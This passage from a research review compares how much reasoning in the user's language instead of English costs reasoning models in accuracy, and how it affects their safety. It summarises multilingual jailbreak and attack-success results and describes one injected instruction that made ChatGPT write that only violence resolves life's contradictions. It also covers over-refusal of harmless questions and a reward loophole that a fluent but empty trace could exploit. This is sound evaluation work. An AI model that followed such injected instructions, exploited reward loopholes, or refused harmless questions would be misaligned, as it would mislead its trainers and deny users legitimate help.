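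Such a small bonus can outweigh only a small difference in accuracy. If the model's success rate is p when it reasons in the user's language and q when it reasons in English, its average rewards are 0.2 + 0.9p and 0.1 + 0.9q, leaving aside penalties for length. The user's language earns the higher reward only if q − p is less than 1/9, or about 11 percentage points. In the Ukrainian example the gap is 83 points, so Magistral's bonus would not stop the move to English. DeepSeek's reward, with a correct answer worth 1, would favour the user's language at any gap below 100 points.

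Magistral's languages were probably close enough for the small bonus to work. Here are the scores of Magistral Medium on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 64 runs, with the trace and answer in the language of the question:

| Language | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| English | 73.6% |
| Spanish | 69.3% |
| French | 68.5% |
| German | 66.8% |
| Italian | 66.7% |
| Russian | 65.0% |
| Chinese | 63.7% |

Scores are 4.3 to 9.9 points lower than in English. The reasoning language may not be the cause, because the model Mistral started from lost about as much on the translated problems. Mistral also reports that Magistral can reason in arbitrary languages, but all six languages in the table have plenty of training text. For a language like Swahili or Telugu, where reasoning in English is often far more accurate, a bonus of 0.1 looks too small.

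### Fine-tuning and rewards in Greek

Kirouane and Petrocheilos, of Sophea AI in Athens, used both kinds of training and measured the effect of each. They started with four open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA. On 1,000 Greek questions, the Qwen model produced no trace in which at least 90% of the letters were Greek, and most traces mixed Greek and English.

The training questions were translated from public English datasets, and commercial models solved most of them from scratch in Greek. Reasoning traces were kept only if their final answers were correct. The full set had about 59,000 examples with traces and nearly as many without.

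After the first version of the training, the Qwen model reasoned in Greek on almost every Greek question, but it also did so on all 1,000 questions where the prompt told it to reason in English. It could still reason in English, since models with this kind of training did so on English questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos then retrained the models on pairs that matched each Greek problem and trace with its English original. After retraining, all four models reasoned in Greek on 97% to 98% of Greek questions and in English on English ones.

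The retrained models followed instructions to reason in Greek more often than instructions to reason in English. All four reasoned in Greek about English questions at least 84% of the time when asked. When asked to reason in English about Greek questions, the Qwen model did so 45% of the time, the OpenAI model 62.5%, and the two NVIDIA models never. The pairs don't explain these differences between models, because all four had the same training data. The pairs also made the OpenAI model worse at following requests to reason in English about Greek questions, which it had done 95% of the time after the first version.

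After fine-tuning, the Qwen model also omitted the required answer line on 24% of Greek questions and put the answer inside the trace on 3.5%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos then used reinforcement learning with 2,000 prompts and rewards that a program could check. They gave one copy of the model random rewards as a control.

| Reward | Greek traces | Answer line missing | Answer inside the trace | Reasons in English on request |
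|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after fine-tuning) | 98.0% | 24.1% | 3.5% | 44.8% |
| Random | 98.1% | 22.1% | 3.6% | 44.1% |
| Correct, well-formatted, finished in time | 98.2% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 48.8% |
| Also for the right language | 98.0% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 45.9% |
| Also for following language instructions | 98.3% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 53.9% |

The rewards almost eliminated both formatting faults, and the random control rules out the extra training as the cause. Instruction following improved by 9 points, less than the 15-point rise to at least 60% that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had set in advance as their criterion for success.

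The model did not revert to English even without a reward for using Greek. In the Ukrainian experiments, by contrast, training with a reward for correct answers nearly eliminated the model's use of the user's language. A likely reason is that the Greek model already wrote almost all its attempts in Greek, so there were few successful English ones to reinforce. The training was also short.

Rewards computed by a program can have loopholes. Before training, Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested their reward on 28 kinds of fake response. A draft version gave a full score to a fluent Greek trace that contained no calculation. They fixed this by requiring each trace to contain an intermediate result.

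Accuracy scores showed little of the change in the traces. In one comparison, the original Qwen model and a fine-tuned version both scored 72.9%, but the original wrote a median of 1,010 words per trace in a mixture of scripts, while the fine-tuned version wrote 150 in Greek. Traces with fewer words did not always use fewer tokens, because a Greek word takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens as an English one. The median trace fell from 1,788 tokens to 586 in the Qwen model but rose from 396 to 640 in the OpenAI model.

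The scores themselves were also unreliable. Three training runs differing only in random seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points, though nearly all the traces were in Greek each time. The scoring program also misread Greek numbers, parsing 17.500, the Greek form of seventeen and a half thousand, as 17.5. With the same questions and the same answer language, accuracy with Greek and English reasoning differed by 1.4 points, well within chance. An earlier comparison had suggested that Greek reasoning lowered accuracy by 17.5 points, but it used different questions for the two languages.

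Kirouane and Petrocheilos's results suggest that fine-tuning reduced accuracy, although they conclude that it barely changed. All four released models scored below their originals on mathematics, commonsense and logic, which would be unlikely to happen through random variation alone. Much of the loss comes from responses that lacked an answer line. Among responses that had one, the fine-tuned Qwen model scored 95.8% on mathematics, against 96.0% for the original, but it was still 4 points lower on commonsense.

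The measure of Greek reasoning counts letters. This works for Greek because it has its own alphabet, but it could not tell Spanish from English. It also can't show whether a Greek reader could follow the reasoning. Sentences in about 150 traces per condition were labelled by language, but nobody otherwise read the traces to check.

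## What does reasoning in the user's language cost in accuracy?

Models usually answer less accurately when they reason in the user's language than when they reason in English. The loss ranges from nothing to more than 40 percentage points, depending on the language, the model and the difficulty of the problem. Nearly all the measurements come from mathematics and science, where a program can check the answers.

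Tam and colleagues tested four open models on the MATH-500 problems in seven languages other than English. Each model worked on the same problems with an English prefill and with one in the problem's language. The table shows the four models' average accuracy, followed by how many points higher each model scored with English traces.

| Problem language | English traces | User's-language traces | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
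|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.7% | 85.9% | +5.2 | −1.4 | +1.8 | +2.0 |
| Russian | 86.7% | 81.6% | +19.0 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Korean | 83.7% | 75.4% | +28.2 | +0.6 | +2.4 | +1.8 |
| Spanish | 88.0% | 72.5% | +33.4 | +22.2 | −1.0 | +7.2 |
| Japanese | 84.9% | 66.3% | +42.0 | +21.6 | +2.8 | +7.6 |
| Telugu | 70.0% | 46.2% | +25.4 | +31.8 | +19.2 | +18.6 |
| Swahili | 57.4% | 25.9% | +33.2 | +37.8 | +12.2 | +42.8 |

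The advantage of English, averaged over the seven languages, is about 27 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 16 for the 14-billion-parameter model, 11.5 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 5.4 for QwQ-32B. With 500 problems, a difference of one or two points could easily be due to chance, so QwQ-32B shows a clear loss only in Telugu and Swahili.

Larger models tend to lose less accuracy, but models of similar size can lose very different amounts. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are about equally large and solve similar shares of the Swahili problems when they reason in English (67.8% and 72.4%). When they reason in Swahili, QwQ-32B solves 55.6% and Qwen3-30B-A3B only 29.6%. The difference presumably comes from their training.

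Reasoning in Spanish lowers accuracy more on average than reasoning in Korean or Russian, even though Spanish has plenty of training text. About nine-tenths of the Spanish loss comes from the two R1-Distill models, while QwQ-32B loses no accuracy when it reasons in Spanish.

English traces remove only part of the disadvantage of a low-resource language. They raise Swahili accuracy from 25.9% to 57.4%, about halfway to the 88.0% the models reach in Spanish. The remaining gap must come from the models misreading the Swahili or from errors in the problems, which Tam and colleagues translated with Google Translate.

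The gaps are mostly smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic and professional subjects. Tam and colleagues used 32 of the subjects and again averaged accuracy over the four models. When the models reasoned in the user's language instead of English, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 80.2% in Chinese, from 83.8% to 78.7% in Spanish, from 80.8% to 74.0% in Japanese, from 77.6% to 71.2% in Korean, and from 48.8% to 35.3% in Swahili. Guessing gives 25%, so the models could use little of their knowledge when they reasoned in Swahili.

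### The price of compliance

A user who wants to read a model's reasoning can ask for it in their own language. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models comply and how complying affects their accuracy. Its benchmark, XReasoning, has 370 questions in each of 11 languages. It combines school arithmetic from MGSM with harder questions from the AIME and from GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions with four answer options. GPT-4o-mini translated the harder questions.

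They first instructed each model to reason in a particular language, then added a prefill in that language. In the table, the figure before each arrow is with the instruction alone, and the figure after it is with the prefill added. Skywork-OR1 is another family of open reasoning models.

| Model | Test | Traces in the requested language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | AIME | 48.5% → 90.7% | 17.4% → 8.3% |
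| R1-Distill 32B | AIME | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| R1-Distill 32B | GPQA | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
| R1-Distill 32B | MGSM | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | AIME | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | GPQA | 32.8% → 94.7% | 53.6% → 39.8% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | MGSM | 83.1% → 98.6% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

When the models were only instructed to reason in a given language, they often used another. R1-Distill 32B reasoned in English almost every time it was asked to reason in French, and mostly in Chinese when it was asked to reason in Japanese.

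The drops in the table understate the effect of switching a trace's language, because many traces were already in the requested language. For R1-Distill 32B on the AIME, the prefill changed the language of about 52% of traces and lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. If it didn't affect accuracy on the other traces, accuracy on the switched traces fell by about 16 points. The same calculation gives about 24 points for Skywork-OR1 32B.

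Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned R1-Distill 7B on translated mathematics problems with worked traces. With only 100 examples, the share of traces in the requested language rose to nearly 100% for Thai and Telugu and about 80% for Japanese. Accuracy fell, and training on 250 examples recovered little of the loss. When asked to reason in Japanese, the model trained on 250 Japanese examples scored 9.0% on the AIME, down from 14.6%, and 42.9% on MGSM, down from 50.7%.

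After fine-tuning, the model's GPQA score fell from 27.4% to 9.3%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A model can score that low only if many of its responses contain no usable answer, so the drop probably doesn't measure how well it reasons in Japanese. Averaging the fine-tuned model's parameters with the original's brought GPQA back to 21.6% and MGSM to 50.5%, but the AIME score stayed low, at 7.9%.

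### What size and training change

A small fine-tuning run may be too little training. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the whole development of a model. It compared English traces with traces in the language of the question for nine languages, from French and Chinese to Telugu and Swahili. The baseline was English questions with English traces. An answer counted only if it was correct and at least 90% of the response was in the required language.

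The R1-Distill models built on Qwen range from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and share the same later training. With English traces, the larger models came close to the baseline in most languages. With traces in the user's language, even the 32-billion-parameter model did no better in any language than the 7-billion-parameter model did in English. On AIME problems, the largest model scored an average of 28.8 points lower with traces in the user's language than with English traces.

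Two other large models showed the same gap. A 70-billion-parameter Llama distilled from R1 solved 52.6% of AIME problems with English traces and 24.2% with traces in the user's language, and NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B solved 65.5% and 24.7%. The language rule exaggerates some of these losses. In Japanese, the 70-billion-parameter model often slipped into Chinese, and only 25.3% of its responses met the rule, so it could not have scored higher than that however well it reasoned.

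**Pretraining.** The Berkeley researchers fine-tuned several base models on the same 20,000 English traces. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is Qwen2.5-7B further trained on over a trillion tokens of mathematical text in English and Chinese. That extra text raised average MATH-500 accuracy with English traces from 80.4% to 81.4%, but lowered it with user's-language traces from 32.3% to 12.6%. Accuracy with Chinese traces fell from 76.2% to 39.8%, even though the extra text included Chinese. Qwen3-8B-Base, which was pretrained on text in 119 languages, reached 90.4% with English traces and 62.0% with user's-language traces.

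**Later training.** The researchers kept the training data at 1,000 traces and changed only their language. When the models had to reason in the user's language, those trained on translated traces scored 44.9 points higher on MATH-500 and 12.8 points higher on the AIME than those trained on the English originals. When reasoning in Telugu, a model trained on 1,000 Telugu traces solved 15.3% of AIME problems, while one trained on 20,000 English traces solved 3.3%. Training in Telugu narrowed the gap with English reasoning but didn't close it, since the model trained on 20,000 English traces solved 34.0% of the Telugu problems when it could reason in English.

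The types of error also changed with the reasoning language. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the 70-billion-parameter model's wrong AIME answers, counting only responses in the required language. With English traces, 47.6% of the errors were faulty reasoning steps and 0.7% were output failures, such as repeating a phrase endlessly. With traces in the user's language, the shares were 34.4% and 11.3%.

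### Harder problems and longer traces

Saji and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning in English grows with difficulty. They tested six open models on MGSM and on GPQA Diamond, the harder part of GPQA, with four runs each. Reasoning in English generally gave more correct answers on both, with a much larger gap on GPQA Diamond. However, the two benchmarks were tested in different languages. Five of the six on GPQA Diamond are Indian languages, most of them low-resource, and the gap was smaller for Danish, the sixth.

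The Berkeley study avoids this problem by using nearly the same languages on hard and easier tests. On MMLU-ProX, a multilingual multiple-choice exam, traces in the user's language were about as accurate as English ones for high- and mid-resource languages, and at 32 billion parameters Chinese and French traces were more accurate than English ones. The researchers attribute this to shorter traces, but length may not be the whole explanation, because a multiple-choice exam also tests knowledge more than calculation.

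The lengths themselves show another cost. These are the average responses of the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, in thousands of tokens:

| Language | AIME, English traces | AIME, user's language | MMLU-ProX, English traces | MMLU-ProX, user's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 11.0 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Chinese | 11.0 | 15.7 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Japanese | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Thai | 11.1 | 18.9 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
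| Swahili | 11.7 | 23.0 | 3.4 | 8.5 |
| Marathi | 11.1 | 28.3 | 2.9 | 17.3 |
| Telugu | 10.7 | 31.1 | 3.0 | 26.7 |

Across all the languages tested, responses were 1.7 times as long on the AIME and 2.9 times as long on MMLU-ProX when the model reasoned in the user's language. Users therefore wait longer and, where a provider charges by the token, pay more. The responses are longer partly because many languages, such as Greek, need more tokens per word than English. That can't explain the results for Telugu, where the average AIME response came close to the limit of 32,768 tokens, so most of those responses must have reached the limit before finishing.

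Qi and colleagues set a limit about half as high, at 16,392 tokens. In the Berkeley measurements, the average AIME response in Japanese, Thai, Swahili or Telugu is longer than that. Qi's models therefore probably lost some accuracy because they reached the token limit, and the gap might have been smaller with a higher limit.

French traces were shorter than English ones, but this isn't clearly an advantage, because a trace may be short just because the model did less work. Saji and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, tested on MGSM, checked its results and abandoned failed approaches less often when it reasoned in the question's language.

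### Is the cost shrinking?

Most of these models had learned to reason almost entirely from English traces, so they had much more practice reasoning in English than in the other languages compared. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah, 2026) controlled for this difference by training two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base for each of five languages. Both copies learned from the same questions and answers in that language, but one was trained on reasoning traces in that language and the other on English traces. Each copy trained on 10 to 11 billion tokens, drawn from about 500,000 examples per language.

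The table gives average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and coding, followed by accuracy on one of those tests, the AIME.

| Language | Five tests, user's-language traces | Five tests, English traces | AIME, user's-language traces | AIME, English traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4% | 75.0% | 55.7% | 62.8% |
| German | 72.6% | 75.7% | 54.6% | 62.1% |
| Spanish | 72.4% | 74.3% | 56.1% | 61.3% |
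| Chinese | 70.8% | 73.9% | 53.9% | 59.1% |
| Swahili | 67.0% | 70.5% | 47.7% | 59.7% |

The average accuracy gap is only 1.9 to 3.5 points, but it is 5 to 12 points on the AIME. The Berkeley researchers had found a 24-point AIME gap with the same base model after training on English traces alone. On MGSM, the model that reasoned in Swahili scored 93.2%, higher than the 89.7% of its English-reasoning counterpart.

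The language of the trace also mattered much less than whether the model had trained on Swahili at all. A third copy, trained only in English, averaged 38.0% on the Swahili tests. Training on Swahili questions and answers raised the average to 70.5% with English traces and 67.0% with Swahili traces.

Lasbordes and colleagues call the accuracy gap they measured an upper bound because machine translation added errors to the traces in every language except English. The gap might well shrink with better traces, but it is an upper bound only for this kind of model and training. Production models go through several more stages of training, and nobody knows whether those stages would improve reasoning in English and the user's language equally.

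They also narrowed the accuracy gap without further training. Training had changed the middle layers in similar ways across languages, but the first and last layers in more language-specific ways, so they replaced ten middle layers of the French-reasoning model with those of the English one. The new model still reasoned in French, and the swap closed 89% of the gap to English reasoning. Similar swaps closed 83% of the gap in German, 60% in Swahili, 27% in Chinese and all of it in Spanish. Layers from the German or Chinese model did not improve the French one, so the gain came from something the English model had learned better.

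The length of the training examples may be the most useful clue to how much accuracy is lost on safety tasks. In the English collection that Lasbordes and colleagues translated, the mathematics examples average 19,369 tokens and the safety examples only 739. If the loss of accuracy from reasoning in another language grows with the length of the trace, it should be small when a model decides whether to refuse a request, at least in languages that the model reads well.

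Dobler and colleagues found a similar difference with reinforcement learning. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on generated puzzles and compared a bonus for correct answers reached by reasoning in English with the same bonus for reasoning in the language of the prompt. In the languages used in training, average scores were 1.3 to 4.1 points higher with the English bonus, depending on the model. The difference was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, and for a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model it exceeded 10 points on easy mathematics in some languages. But the comparison covers only cases in which the model already reasoned in the prompt's language at least occasionally, so it leaves out the models that would have been hardest to train to do so.

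The Japanese-reasoning model described in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* scored about as well as English-reasoning models on most tests written in English. It scored lower on the Japanese versions of GPQA and of PolyMath, a mathematics test, although reasoning in Japanese might be expected to help there. This may be because most of its training tasks were in English. Responses were limited to 4,096 tokens, so these scores provide little evidence about long reasoning in Japanese.

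Models without such training still lose accuracy in 2026 papers when they reason in the user's language. *MET* (2026) reports that one such model, Qwen3-4B, lost about 2 points on a test of moral reasoning. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, found that reasoning in English was equal or better throughout, with wider gaps in low-resource languages.

The exception in *DeepSEA* was a frontier model, which did almost equally well on MGSM whether or not it reasoned in the user's language, even in low-resource languages. But MGSM is school arithmetic, and when a model solves nearly all of it, any gap between languages will be small. The loss in accuracy has clearly shrunk for models that train on enough reasoning in the user's language. For the strongest models, it may be close to zero on easy problems, but harder tests would be needed to tell whether it is gone.

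### Misreading the question in English

Models that reason in English can also mistranslate the question, as happened with the Hindi pen-pal problem. To estimate how common such errors are, Saji and colleagues took the questions that QwQ-32B had answered wrongly after reasoning in English. They asked GPT-4o-mini whether each trace had left out or mistranslated any information in the question. On MGSM, GPT-4o-mini flagged these errors in 77% of the wrong answers in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones. On GPQA Diamond, the figures were 44% and 33%.

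Native speakers of Hindi, Malayalam and Bengali judged 150 of the MGSM cases under the same instructions. They agreed with GPT-4o-mini 77% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, which is only moderate agreement. (Kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.) But GPT-4o-mini missed about as many translation errors as it wrongly reported, so the overall share of translation errors it reported is probably more reliable than its individual verdicts.

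The 77% is a share of the wrong answers only, so it doesn't show that reasoning in the user's language would improve overall accuracy. Suppose a model reasons in English about 100 Bengali questions and gets 10 wrong, 8 of them through mistranslation. Even if reasoning in Bengali corrected all 8, accuracy would fall from 90% to 83% if the model also got 15 of the 90 previously correct answers wrong. Saji and colleagues' results look similar, since English traces had their largest advantage in the low-resource languages, where mistranslation was also most common.

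The judge also saw only the English trace. It didn't check whether the model got the same question right when reasoning in Bengali, so switching to Bengali may not correct some of the 8. It also didn't examine traces that led to correct answers. Those may contain omissions too, so an omission in a trace with a wrong answer doesn't necessarily explain the error.

A model that misunderstands questions in Bengali may do so whatever language it reasons in. Lasbordes and colleagues found evidence for this in models they had trained to reason in one language. They gave each model the same tests in that language and in English, and it reasoned in its trained language both times. The Swahili model averaged 67.0% on Swahili questions and 72.4% on English ones, although its fine-tuning included no English. The Chinese model scored 3.7 points higher on English questions, and the French, German and Spanish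 models scored 1.3 or 1.4 points higher. The Swahili model did worse on Swahili questions even though it didn't need to translate them, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in understanding Swahili.

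## Does reasoning in English make refusals more accurate?

The idea that a model is safer when it thinks in English dates from 2023, before reasoning models existed. The first experiment found a large benefit, but a later one that controlled the language of reasoning models' traces found almost none on average. Neither included harmless requests, so neither measured refusal accuracy.

### Telling ChatGPT to think in English

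*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced XSafety, a safety test with 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages. It covers 14 kinds of problem, from insults to attempts to override a model's instructions, with 200 prompts for each. Most of the prompts came from a Chinese test. The researchers removed those tied to Chinese culture, translated the rest with Google Translate, and paid professional translators to correct the results in two rounds. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the English prompts and to an average of 15.9% in the other languages. The rate was 8.1% in Chinese and 37.4% in Bengali.

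To apply ChatGPT's English safety training to other languages, Wang and colleagues added an instruction: "Please think in English and then generate the response in the original language." They tested it in four languages on three categories of prompt, which were ethics and morality, insults, and crime. These are the shares of unsafe answers:

| Prompt language | No instruction | Told to think in English |
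|---|---|---|
| Russian | 13.0% | 2.7% |
| Chinese | 15.2% | 7.7% |
| French | 15.4% | 8.1% |
| Japanese | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| Average | 16.8% | 9.7% |

With 600 prompts per language, unsafe answers fell from about 78 to 16 in Russian but only from about 142 to 122 in Japanese. The Japanese drop could be partly due to chance.

One Chinese prompt asked how to deal with conflict, then told the model to ignore the question and write that only violence can resolve life's contradictions. ChatGPT wrote the sentence, but with the added instruction it apologised and declined, much as it did when the prompt was in English. Wang and colleagues take this similarity as support for their explanation that safety training in English had taken effect.

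But GPT-3.5 is not a reasoning model and wrote no trace, so nobody can tell whether it used English before it answered. The instruction may have worked in some other way. For example, any extra English sentence might make the model respond more as it does to English prompts. Comparing the instruction with "think in French" or "think carefully" would have helped to settle this, but the published results compare it only with no instruction.

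ChatGPT also judged whether each answer was safe, after Google Translate had turned it into English. Human annotators agreed with it in 88.5% of 1,400 cases. An error rate of 11.5% is large when the unsafe rates themselves are 10% to 17%. In a further check on ChatGPT's answers, the unsafe rate in Russian was 12.6% according to the automatic judge and 8.7% according to people. Such errors matter less when the comparison is within one language, unless they depend on the style of the answer. They might here, because the instruction led to answers that began with an apology, which a judge may readily accept as safe.

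The most serious gap is the lack of harmless prompts. The table would look the same if the instruction just made ChatGPT more likely to refuse any prompt, harmful or not.

### Fixing the language of the trace

Tam and colleagues ran a more direct test on the same four reasoning models they had used for mathematics. They took 2,000 English prompts from a collection of a million real chatbot conversations, choosing ones that had triggered OpenAI's moderation filter, and translated them into seven languages to create a set called LMSYS-Toxic. Each model answered with an English prefill and with one in the language of the prompt. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four models.

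| Prompt language | English traces | User's-language traces | English minus user's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 7.7% | 7.4% | +0.3 |
| Spanish | 12.3% | 13.3% | −1.0 |
| Russian | 11.5% | 16.1% | −4.6 |
| Swahili | 3.5% | 3.6% | −0.1 |
| Japanese | 9.9% | 9.5% | +0.4 |
| Telugu | 0.8% | 1.6% | −0.8 |
| Korean | 4.6% | 3.8% | +0.8 |

The average rate of harmful answers to harmful prompts over the seven languages is 7.2% with English traces and 7.9% with traces in the user's language. On this evidence, forcing a model to reason in the user's language leads to about 7 more harmful answers per thousand harmful prompts. Nearly all of that increase comes from Russian, where it is 46 per thousand. The average for the other six languages is 6.5% with either kind of trace.

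The same change of language cost these models far more in mathematics, especially in Swahili, where the attack success rate barely moved.

Each figure in the table is based on about 8,000 answers, so the differences in Chinese, Japanese and Swahili could easily be due to chance, but the Russian difference is far too large for that. The rate in Telugu doubled with Telugu traces, which also looks like a real but very small effect.

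Leaving out Chinese, Tam and colleagues' averages show that reasoning in the user's language gave fewer harmful answers than reasoning in English for Japanese and Korean, but more for Spanish, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. These results don't support one of their main findings, that reasoning outside English and Chinese reduces toxicity, or the trade-off they describe between performance and safety. The paper's opening illustration shows a model that detects a toxic request when it reasons in Japanese but not when it reasons in English. Such cases may well occur, but the two rates of harmful answers for Japanese differ by only 4 in a thousand. The abstract's more careful claim, that the effect on safety depends on the language, fits the results better.

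The stronger claim seems to be based on the two larger models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For these models, English reasoning traces raised the attack success rate by 1 to 3.5 points in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Spanish, and lowered it in Russian. The paper gives no separate safety table for each model, but these ranges and the averages together allow some inference about the two smaller R1-Distill models.

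In Spanish, the average difference over four models is −1.0, so the four differences add up to −4. The differences for the two larger models add up to between +2 and +7, so those for the two smaller models must add up to between −6 and −11. English traces therefore lowered the smaller models' attack success rate by 3 to 5.5 points on average. The same calculation gives a smaller benefit from English traces in Chinese and Japanese, and doesn't settle whether there is one in Korean.

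English reasoning therefore appears to have made the weaker models safer and the stronger ones slightly less safe, except in Russian. In Spanish, this pattern matches the mathematics results, in which the two smaller models lost far more accuracy than the larger ones. A model that reasons badly in a language may also judge requests badly in it. The safety and mathematics results don't match in Chinese, though, because the 14-billion-parameter model was slightly better at mathematics when it reasoned in Chinese.

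The choice of prompts also limits the test. OpenAI's filter mainly covered sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content, so the results may not apply to requests for help with hacking or weapons.

### How much do the first words matter?

The wording of a prefill, in any language, can directly affect whether a model refuses. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi studied four open reasoning models. When they fixed a particular reasoning trace, the model's decision to refuse or comply varied much less between attempts, so the trace influences the decision. In distilled models, small differences in the trace's opening sentence could fully determine that decision. Models distilled from the same teacher showed the same patterns, and both R1-Distill models in the LMSYS-Toxic test share a teacher.

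This fits Ri and colleagues' finding that a refusal is often predictable before the model writes its trace. It also complicates the comparison between languages, because the prefills differ in meaning as well as language. "Okay", for example, could make a model more likely to agree with the user.

If Tam and colleagues used the same openings as in their mathematics tests, differences in the openings' wording matter less in two cases. The Russian opening, "Хорошо", means roughly "okay" or "good", so wording can't easily explain why models did much better in Russian with English traces. The Korean opening for QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B also means "good", yet those models did worse in Korean with English traces.

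A better experiment would use several openings with different meanings in each language, or substitute whole traces. Fine-tuning a model on translated traces would remove the need for a fixed opening, but it would also change the model.

### Harmful answers take skill

The lowest attack success rates on LMSYS-Toxic are in Telugu and Swahili, the two languages in which the models were worst at mathematics. As with the small model tested in Lao, the low rates may reflect how little the models can do in these languages, since their safety training is unlikely to have worked best there.

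In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) found signs of this in two models that don't write reasoning traces, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They translated English tests into 11 languages with GPT-5-mini and gave both models the same prompts in every language. On the WildJailbreak test, which hides harmful requests inside long role-play stories, Llama's refusal rate in Bengali rose from 28.9% to 56.7%, and Qwen's from 18.9% to 60.0%.

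The answers that weren't refusals also became less harmful outside English, so the change may not mean that the models were safer. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average harmfulness of these answers fell from 73 to 51 for Llama and from 73 to 55 for Qwen. Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that the models were less able to follow the role-play. The limit of 768 tokens per answer may also have lowered the scores, because it cut off more of the answers in other languages. Truncation lowers harmfulness scores but hardly affects refusals, which usually come in the first sentences.

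When requests were simple, Llama refused 97.5% of the unsafe prompts in a test called XSTest in English, but only 69.5% in Turkish. The same model can therefore look safer in another language than in English when requests are complicated, but less safe when they are simple.

Other tests sorted the answers and found that some harmless-looking ones were failures rather than refusals. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* audits non-harmful answers from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. When the request was in English, 70.1% of these answers were genuine refusals and 23.8% were failures to produce a usable answer. In six other languages, between 23.3% and 60.8% were genuine refusals and between 37.5% and 71.2% were failures. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports the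 same pattern in models that also read images. Attacks succeeded less often in several low-resource languages, but the models didn't refuse more often. The paper calls this robustness-by-failure.

English can remove this accidental protection. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested persuasive Punjabi prompts about illegal activities. When the researchers told the model to always answer in English, the average attack success rate rose from 68.9% to 82.2%. This instruction changed the language of the answer rather than the trace, but an English trace might have a similar effect by helping the model work out what a harmful request asks for and how to carry it out.

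Poor reasoning in the user's language could explain some of the low rates of harmful answers when models reason in that language, especially in Swahili. It is a weaker explanation for QwQ-32B's results. Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Spanish were the four languages in which English traces made that model more likely to give harmful answers, and it did about as well in mathematics when it reasoned in those languages as in English.

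The problem persists in newer models. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo-3.1-32B gave harmful answers to 25.1% of harmful prompts in Bengali and 25.8% in Albanian, but only 7.8% in Amharic, which has much less text available. The rates for GPT-OSS-20B, which always writes a trace, were 0.3% in Bengali, 2.3% in Amharic and 2.4% in Basque.

### Refusing harmless questions

XSTest also has 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a computer process, alongside its 200 unsafe prompts. It can therefore measure refusal accuracy, as XSafety and LMSYS-Toxic can't. Al Sahili and colleagues report these results for Qwen2.5-7B, from which the last column follows:

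| Prompt language | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 6.4% | 88.2% |
| Chinese | 80.8% | 13.0% | 84.2% |
| Russian | 83.1% | 18.1% | 82.4% |
| Polish | 80.7% | 17.1% | 81.9% |
| Hindi | 83.9% | 19.8% | 81.8% |
| Turkish | 75.1% | 20.6% | 77.5% |
| Persian | 76.6% | 22.9% | 76.9% |

Over-refusal was higher in all 11 languages than in English, where it was 6.4%. It ranged from 13.0% in Chinese to 23.7% in Bengali. The model's refusal accuracy is 4 to 6 points lower in Chinese, Russian, Polish and Hindi than in English because it refuses two to three times as many harmless questions. A test made up only of unsafe prompts would not show this gap, since the model does about equally well on them in all five languages.

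Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem. It refused fewer unsafe prompts in most other languages than in English, but its over-refusal did not differ significantly between English and any other language. In Turkish it refused 10.7% of the harmless questions, its lowest rate outside English, so it seems to have become less likely to refuse prompts in general, whether safe or unsafe.

Translation may account for part of these differences. Al Sahili and colleagues used another model, Gemma-3-12B, to label each language version of every safety prompt as harmful or harmless without seeing the others. Of the prompts it labeled harmful in English, it labeled 6.7% harmless after translation. But its labels differed from the original ones on 11.3% of the English prompts, so many of those changes could be labeling errors. The researchers had not yet completed their planned check by bilingual people.

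Neither Llama nor Qwen wrote a trace, so these results don't show what English reasoning would do, only where it could help most. If an English trace halved Qwen's over-refusal in Bengali and left its answers to harmful prompts unchanged, refusal accuracy on XSTest would rise by 6 to 7 points, but accuracy on a test like LMSYS-Toxic would not improve.

### Turning reasoning on and off

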